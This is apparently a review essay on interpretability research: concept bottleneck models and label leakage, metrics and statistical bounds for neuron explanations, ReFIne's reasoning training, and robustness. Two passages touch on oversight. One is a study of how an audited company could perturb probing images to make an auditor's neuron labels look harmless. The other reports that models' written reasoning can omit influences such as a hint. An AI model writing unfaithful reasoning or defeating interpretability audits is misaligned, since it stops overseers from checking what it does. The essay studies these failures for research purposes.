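Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that if a concept layer has random weights and at least as many concepts as the backbone has features, a linear last layer can reproduce any linear classifier built on those features. With k concepts and d features, where k is less than d, the upper bound on the expected squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it shrinks as concepts are added. The theorem helps explain a 2023 experiment by An Yan and colleagues, in which randomly selected concepts came close to the accuracy of carefully selected ones once there were enough of them.

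The objection applies to the group's earlier work on Label-free CBM. Its ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts for a backbone with 2,048 features, more than twice as many as the theorem requires. The model's sparse last layer limited the leakage, but nobody had worked out how much sparsity was enough. Good accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

### VLG-CBM's remedies and their limits

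Srivastava and his co-authors made two changes. First, they trained the concept layer on evidence that a concept is visible somewhere in the image. A language model again proposes concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for whatever a text describes, draws a box around each one it finds. A concept counts as present if the detector's confidence is high enough. This also removes concepts that no image can show, such as "loud music", which Label-free CBM had included.

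The second change was a cap on the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class in the last layer. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a cap of five, so that a person can check every concept behind a decision. Showing people only the five most important concepts of a model that uses more isn't enough, because the others can also affect its predictions. When the researchers deleted all but the five largest weights for each class, 49% of Label-free CBM's predictions on bird photographs changed, compared with 0.1% of VLG-CBM's.

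The table shows accuracy with NEC capped at five. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species. LaBo is an earlier concept model that works only with a CLIP backbone. The concepts in the random layer are untrained and have no meaning.

| Images and backbone | Random layer | LaBo | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 24.3% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | – | 60.3% | 73.2% |
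| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 42.0% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | – | 53.5% | 75.8% |

VLG-CBM wins every comparison, and on ImageNet it comes within about 3 points of the ordinary ResNet-50. But the random layer's result in the last row casts doubt on the idea that a cap of five controls leakage. With meaningless concepts, the model still classified 68.9% of the birds correctly, far more than Label-free CBM did. A likely reason is that this ResNet-18 had already learned to separate the 200 species, so even a few random mixtures of its features contained most of the information needed to identify them.

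A more serious problem is how VLG-CBM labels concepts. For each training image, the detector searches only for the concepts that the language model proposed for that image's class. If "red head" is listed for only one woodpecker species, the training data will mark it as present only in photographs of that species, and the concept neuron can learn to recognize the species instead of the red head.

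De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, tested this by replacing VLG-CBM's concepts with random words. On CUB, the model nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction. They then had the detector search every image for every concept, which removes this shortcut. With the real concepts, the model then reached 69.1% accuracy using about five per prediction, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network.

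A cap on the number of concepts can't prevent this kind of leakage, because one concept that stands in for a class is enough to cause it. Part of VLG-CBM's advantage in the table therefore probably comes from class labels that reached the model under concept names. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) used a different test and found that VLG-CBM was the only method that largely avoided leakage on one dataset, but that it had 92% leakage on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits.

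### Concept bottlenecks for language models

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) applied the design to text. For text classification, they largely followed the method of Label-free CBM, using ChatGPT to generate the concepts and a model that compares sentences in place of CLIP. Their model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 98.1% accuracy, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

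That result depends on a correction step. Before training the concept layer, the researchers set a concept's score to zero whenever ChatGPT had proposed the concept for a different class from the text's. Without this step, accuracy on the Yelp reviews was 93.1%. The step removes wrong scores, but it also adds information about the correct class to the concept labels, much as VLG-CBM's detector does. De Santis and colleagues didn't test the language models, but their objection seems to apply here too, and the claim that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy needs to be tested with random concepts.

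Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts could cover everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and her co-authors therefore placed a second layer, with no named concepts, beside the concept layer. The model could then rely on the unnamed layer and ignore the concept layer. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to detect the concepts from the unnamed layer's output, while training that layer to make the classifier's predictions no better than chance.

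They tested steering by setting one concept neuron to 100 and the others to zero, then letting the model write. With four news topics as the concepts, 85% of the texts were on the chosen topic, according to a separate classifier. Without the training against the small classifier, the figure was 52%.

Gao and colleagues class this model as a hybrid, a type that gives up some transparency to keep its abilities. It is not a strict concept bottleneck, since its predictions don't come from named concepts alone. Four topic neurons let a user control what a text is about, but they explain very little about why the model chose a particular word.

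### Interpretable-by-design models in 2026

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) uses Label-free CBM's method where no concept labels are available. Several other papers have tried to replace parts of the method, starting with CLIP and the use of a language model to guess which concepts matter.

De Santis and colleagues dropped both. Their method, M-CBM, draws candidate concepts from what an ordinary network has already learned. It finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4.1 names each component after looking at images that do and don't activate it. This resembles how CLIP-Dissect labels neurons, but De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 mark whether the concept appears in each of about 1,000 images, then train a new concept layer on those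 labels. With about five concepts per prediction, M-CBM reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, 10 points above Label-free CBM under the same limit. Leakage remains a problem, since models trained on random words still did much better than chance.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) is another attempt to do without CLIP. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) keeps CLIP but takes its concepts from CLIP's own image representations, again with a sparse autoencoder. Leakage is now addressed in training as well as evaluation. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty for leakage while the model learns the task.

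For language models, the largest step has come from the company Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built concepts in from the beginning of training, whereas Weng's group added them to a model that others had already trained. They labeled more than a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text using a library of over 33,000 concepts, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model called Steerling-8B with a concept layer just before its output. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the performance penalty from the concept layer did not grow with scale. The Weng group's model with four news topics looks like an early demonstration by comparison, but it has a similar basic design, with concepts on the path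 to the output and a separate channel for everything else.

None of these methods makes the whole network readable. People can inspect how concepts lead to a decision, but an ordinary neural network still computes the concept scores from the input, and it may recognize a concept from the wrong features. *AnyBottle* (2026), which aims for fewer and more coherent concepts, also warns that a model trained to imitate an existing network may reproduce any misleading shortcut that network relies on without exposing it.

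## Whether explanations can be tested and guaranteed

A neuron's description depends on the probing images as well as on the neuron, so someone who alters the images may be able to alter the description. Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, tested how easily this can happen. They imagined an auditor who looks for neurons that respond to particular skin colors, using probing images supplied by the company under audit. The company could leave the network unchanged and make small changes to the images so that the auditor's software gives those neurons harmless labels.

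The researchers studied two labeling methods, Network Dissection and MILAN. They first tested random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 5 of the 255 steps between black and white. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognize scenes, this changed 6% of Network Dissection's labels and more than 28% of MILAN's. With noise of 0.05, the figures were 18% and 42%. MILAN's figures are approximate because its labels are free text, and the researchers had to choose a cutoff for when two descriptions differ. Their cutoff counts minor changes, such as "plants" to "green grass", as well as major ones, such as "birds" to "human faces".

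Deliberate changes had much larger effects. The researchers' algorithm alters images to lower a neuron's activation where its current concept appears and raise it where another concept appears. Altering fewer than 10% of the probing images, by at most 4/255 per pixel, changed Network Dissection's label for more than 95% of the neurons tested in the later layers of two networks. Forcing a particular new label worked less often, for 49% of neurons in the last layer of the scene network and 23% in the last layer of a ResNet-50. In one case, altering 4% of the images changed a neuron's label from "bus" to "bed".

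In the terms of Weng's early work, each successful attack gives an upper bound on the smallest change needed to relabel a neuron. A certificate would give a lower bound, but the paper doesn't provide one.

### Which similarity scores pass basic tests

Even if nobody has tampered with the images, researchers need a way to tell whether a description fits a neuron. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) put the evaluation methods of 19 studies into a common form. Each method lists the neuron's activation on every probing input and whether the concept is present in that input, then uses a formula to turn the two lists into a similarity score. They compared 18 such formulas and evaluation procedures.

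An example from the paper shows why the choice of metric matters. Suppose the probing images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron activates only for the dogs and the cat. The right label is "pet". The paper defines recall as the share of activating images that contain the concept, and precision as the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

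| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and precision gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU gives "pet" the single highest score.

The researchers devised two tests for formulas that score how similar a concept is to a neuron's activity. The missing labels test takes a concept that fits a neuron and randomly deletes half of its labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random labels until there are twice as many, which imitates one that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases, and a formula passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

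Five metrics passed the tests: IoU, the F1-score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Accuracy, the share of inputs on which neuron and concept agree, failed both. Most failures occurred because the metric gives credit for every input where the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Many neurons activate rarely and many concepts appear rarely, so these inputs are common and a bad label barely lowers the score.

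Recall failed the extra labels test completely. Researchers measure recall when they show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether a label fits, so these checks are poorly suited to catching labels that are too broad. The paper lists *CLIP-Dissect* and *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, both from Weng's group, among the works that used roughly this method.

Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. In a harder comparison, they used neurons whose correct labels are known, such as those in the final layer, and measured how consistently each formula ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and accuracy 0.72. However, cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

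### A bound on the error of a similarity score

Even a good formula gives only an estimate when researchers apply it to a limited set of images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how far that estimate can be from the true score over all inputs of the same kind. They noticed that labeling a neuron resembles machine learning in reverse, because researchers look for a human concept that matches part of a network instead of training a network to match a human concept. Standard results about how well a trained model will do on new data can therefore be adapted to neuron labels.

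Their main theorem covers a finite list C of candidate concepts and probing images drawn independently from one source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every concept c on the list satisfies

|estimated score of c − true score of c| ≤ r(δ/|C|)

where |C| is the number of concepts and r is an error bound that depends on the formula and the images. The division by |C| is there because a longer list offers more chances for some concept to look good by luck. For accuracy, with n probing images,

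r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, δ/|C| is 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, ln(2/0.00005) is about 10.6, and the bound is √(10.6/20,000), or about 0.023. If a label has an estimated accuracy of 0.90, its true accuracy is very probably between 0.877 and 0.923. By the same bound, the concept with the highest estimated score has a true score within 0.046 of the best on the list.

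The result is very different for AUROC, the chance that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. If a fraction ρ of the images contain the concept, the bound becomes

r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n )

If each concept appears in one image in 1,000, the bound on the error rises to about 0.73, because only about ten of the 10,000 images contain any given concept. AUROC runs from 0 to 1, and a neuron unrelated to the concept would score 0.5, so with an error of up to 0.73, almost any true score remains possible.

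Accuracy looks like the better choice on these numbers, and in the paper's simulations its estimates did settle down fastest. But the theorem concerns how precisely one can estimate a score, and the sanity tests had already shown that accuracy is a bad score to estimate. One of the paper's own simulated cases makes the problem clear. Scaled to 10,000 images, it looks like this:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
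|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 9 | 491 |
| Neuron inactive | 1 | 9,499 |

The neuron's activation matches the concept's presence or absence in 9,508 images, so accuracy is 95%. But the concept is present in only 9 (1.8%) of the 500 images that activate the neuron. A concept that appeared in none of the images would also have an accuracy of 95%.

Accuracy can even be higher for the worse of two labels. Suppose a second concept is present in 1,000 images, including all 500 that activate the neuron. This label is too broad, but it is more informative than the rare concept. Its accuracy is 95.0%, slightly below the rare concept's 95.1%, while its IoU is 0.5, compared with 0.018 for the rare concept.

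IoU is harder to estimate because it excludes images that neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron. For a neuron that is active on 500 images, the error bound for IoU under the same conditions is about 0.10.

| Similarity score | Sanity tests | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | fails both | 0.023 |
| AUROC, concept in 1 of 1,000 images | fails one | 0.73 |
| IoU, neuron active for 5% of images | passes both | 0.10 |

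Reducing IoU's bound to 0.023 would require about 200,000 images, which is feasible for photographs but probably not for something like medical scans. The theorem, which Yan and colleagues call a guarantee of faithfulness, guarantees it only to the extent that the chosen score measures faithfulness.

### Sets of candidate concepts

The same paper also addresses stability. If a slightly different collection of images would have produced a different label, a user should know that. Yan and colleagues' method, called Bootstrap Explanation, gives each neuron a set of candidate concepts:

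1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new dataset is as large as the original. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Run the labeling method on the new dataset and record the label.
3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Add concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 labels.

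The method works with any labeling technique and takes little extra computing time. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30% to the total time because the slowest step, computing activations, is needed only once.

A single label hides the uncertainty that appears across repeated runs. On a ResNet-50, the most frequent label was chosen in 67% of runs on average for CLIP-Dissect and 79% for Network Dissection. Covering 90% of the runs took about three concepts for CLIP-Dissect and two for Network Dissection. On ConvNeXt, a newer network, Network Dissection's most frequent label was chosen in only 28% of runs, and covering 90% took about seven concepts.

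Under three assumptions, Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The right concept can be left out only if it ranks first in very few of the 100 runs, which is unlikely if each run has a good chance of finding it.

The right concept has to be on the list of candidates. If a neuron responds to snowmobiles and the list has only "snow" and "vehicle", more resampling will not find the right concept.

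The right concept must also have a higher true similarity than every other concept, by some margin. With accuracy as the similarity measure, 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, that margin must be about 0.046 before the theory gives a single run a 95% chance of success. In the example above, the two labels differed by less than 0.001. The "right" concept is defined as the one with the highest true similarity, so a poor similarity measure can make a poor label count as right.

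The third assumption is the most doubtful. The calculation treats the runs as independent, but they all resample one dataset. If every dog in that dataset is standing on grass, a neuron that responds to grass might be labeled "dog" in run after run, and the agreement would not show whether the neuron responds to dogs indoors. If single runs are reliable enough, a user can also raise the calculated probability toward certainty by doing more runs, without collecting any new images. The sets are a useful measure of how much a label depends on the images drawn, but the stated probability is less trustworthy.

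### Statistical guarantees and robustness certificates

The faithfulness theorem and a robustness certificate are both mathematical proofs, but they rule out different things. A certificate covers every change to one image up to a stated size, and it holds regardless of where the image came from.

The faithfulness theorem concerns an average over many images, so a label with a high true score can still be wrong for any particular input. Its bound can also fail if the sample is unrepresentative, and the 95% confidence level applies to one neuron at a time. In a layer with 2,048 neurons, the bound could fail for about 100 of them on average. Extending the 95% confidence to the whole layer at once raises the error bound for accuracy only from 0.023 to 0.030.

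The more serious difference is that the theorem assumes nobody has tampered with the images. It would not protect the auditor in the corruption study, because images that a company has altered are no longer independent draws from the original source. The bootstrap doesn't help either, since every resampled dataset would contain some of the altered images. A worst-case guarantee for a neuron label would have to show that the same concept remains the best match under every permitted change to the probing images. The linear bounds from Weng's early work might be a starting point, since they already limit how much each neuron's activation can change.

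### Explanations that a model writes itself

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of steps before they answer. The steps look like an explanation, but the model may reach its answer in some other way. *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Weng's group, defines trustworthy reasoning by three properties. Interpretability means people can follow and check the steps. Faithfulness means the steps reflect how the model reaches its answer and state everything that influenced it. Reliability means the model assesses its own work and gives a confidence level that matches how often it is right.

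This is more exact than Weng's general use of "trustworthy", and each property comes with measurements. But it leaves out the kind of robustness she studied in her early work. A model could meet all three conditions and still change its answer when the question is slightly reworded.

ReFIne trains a model to restate the problem, list the facts, make a plan, reason, answer and then assess itself. After learning this format from examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and gets rewards. A quarter of the reward is for a correct answer, a quarter for using the sections in the right order, and a quarter for mentioning the earlier sections while reasoning. The last quarter depends on confidence:

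reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Here p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is 90% confident scores 0.99 if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong, so overstating confidence greatly lowers the score when the answer is wrong.

The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3 model this way and compared them with models trained on the same amount of data but rewarded only for correct answers. They report gains of 44.0% in interpretability, 18.8% in faithfulness and 42.4% in reliability across four sets of problems, mostly in mathematics.

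To test faithfulness, the researchers added a hint to each problem, a sentence in which "an authoritative professor" gives the right answer. They then looked at cases where the hint turned a wrong answer into a right one. On competition problems from AIME 2024, the largest ReFIne model mentioned the hint in 96% of these cases, compared with 66% for the ordinary model. On graduate-level science questions, the rates were closer, at 86% and 82%.

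Reliability improved more clearly. On grade-school mathematics, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the largest ReFIne model and 0.71 for its counterpart.

ReFIne's gain in readability depends on who judges it. A language model from the same family as the tested models strongly preferred ReFIne's reasoning. For the largest model, Claude Opus, which is from a different family, judged 52% of comparisons a tie and otherwise preferred ReFIne by 26% to 22%. Human raters preferred ReFIne by 52.4% to 46.7%, a much smaller advantage than the headline gain. ReFIne was also less accurate on harder problems. On AIME 2025, the largest ReFIne model solved 57%, compared with 68% for the ordinary one.

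Sun and colleagues also tested whether the sections before the reasoning affect the answer. They took problems that a model had solved, multiplied the numbers in those sections by factors of two to five, and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by 27 to 50 percentage points for the smallest model and by 4 to 19 for the largest, which often detected the mismatch with the original problem. The sections therefore influence the answer, but the paper leaves open whether the text reflects the computation inside the network.

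### Whether robustness and interpretability help each other

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) used information about neurons to make networks harder to fool. They first examined how successful attacks changed neuron activations in five adversarially trained networks. On average, the activations of neurons important to the correct class fell by 33% and those of neurons important to the wrong class rose by 33%, while other neurons' activations hardly changed.

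Their defense tries to block this shift by running the network twice. The first run predicts the class from a slightly noisy copy of the image. The second keeps the neurons most important to that class, such as 50 out of 640, and switches off nearly all the others. To rank the neurons, the defense either uses CLIP-Dissect with class names as the candidate labels or switches off each neuron in turn and measures how much the class score falls.

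The gains were small. For one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the share of images classified correctly under the worst of nine attacks rose from 56.1% to 57.5% with the CLIP-Dissect ranking and to 57.9% with the ranking that uses no words. It didn't rise with randomly chosen neurons. Knowing which neurons matter to a class therefore helps, but describing them in words doesn't seem necessary, since the ranking without words did at least as well. Kulkarni and Weng measured resistance to particular attacks and offer no certificate, so a stronger attack could still remove the gain.

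Earlier studies disagreed on whether a model that decides through named concepts is more robust than one that doesn't. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) set out to explain the disagreement. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a concept bottleneck model built on the same kind of network. They changed the settings of an image generator rather than pixels, either by shifting its internal code slightly or by flipping named concepts, such as a bird's color.

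On generated images of birds, the concept model changed its answer more often than the ordinary one at every strength of random change, although the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were flipped. On an easier dataset, both models were almost perfectly stable. Under deliberate attack, the concept model was harder to fool through the generator's code but easier to fool through the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept bottleneck changes where a model is vulnerable but doesn't reliably remove the vulnerabilities. They tested only concept layers added to already trained networks, so models trained with concepts from the start might behave differently.

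This work offers less evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret. The corruption study tested only standard networks. Robust ones would have been a natural test, because the study's attack works by raising and lowering activations, and a network whose neurons resist small changes should be harder to relabel. Kulkarni and Weng examined robust networks, but they didn't compare how well the labels fit in robust and standard networks.

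Zhang and colleagues come closest to the "Interpretable Neural Network models with Robustness Guarantees" in the title of Weng's NSF project. They certified a concept model using randomized smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. If the vote is lopsided enough, no change below a certain size can overturn it. With noise of standard deviation σ, that size is

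R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two answers and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is about 0.13.

This interpretable model has a limited guarantee. It covers changes to the generator's code or to a number of concepts, and it applies only to generated images, so it doesn't cover changes to the pixels of a real photograph. It also protects only the final answer, not the concept scores behind it. On bird images, the ordinary network was generally certified against larger changes to the generator's code than the interpretable model was.

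Weng's group doesn't appear to have published a model that combines the named concepts of its concept bottleneck models with the certificates of its certified networks. Kulkarni and Weng's paper, which acknowledges the NSF award, uses interpretability to improve robustness, but the networks it defends are ordinary classifiers and it doesn't guarantee the improvement.
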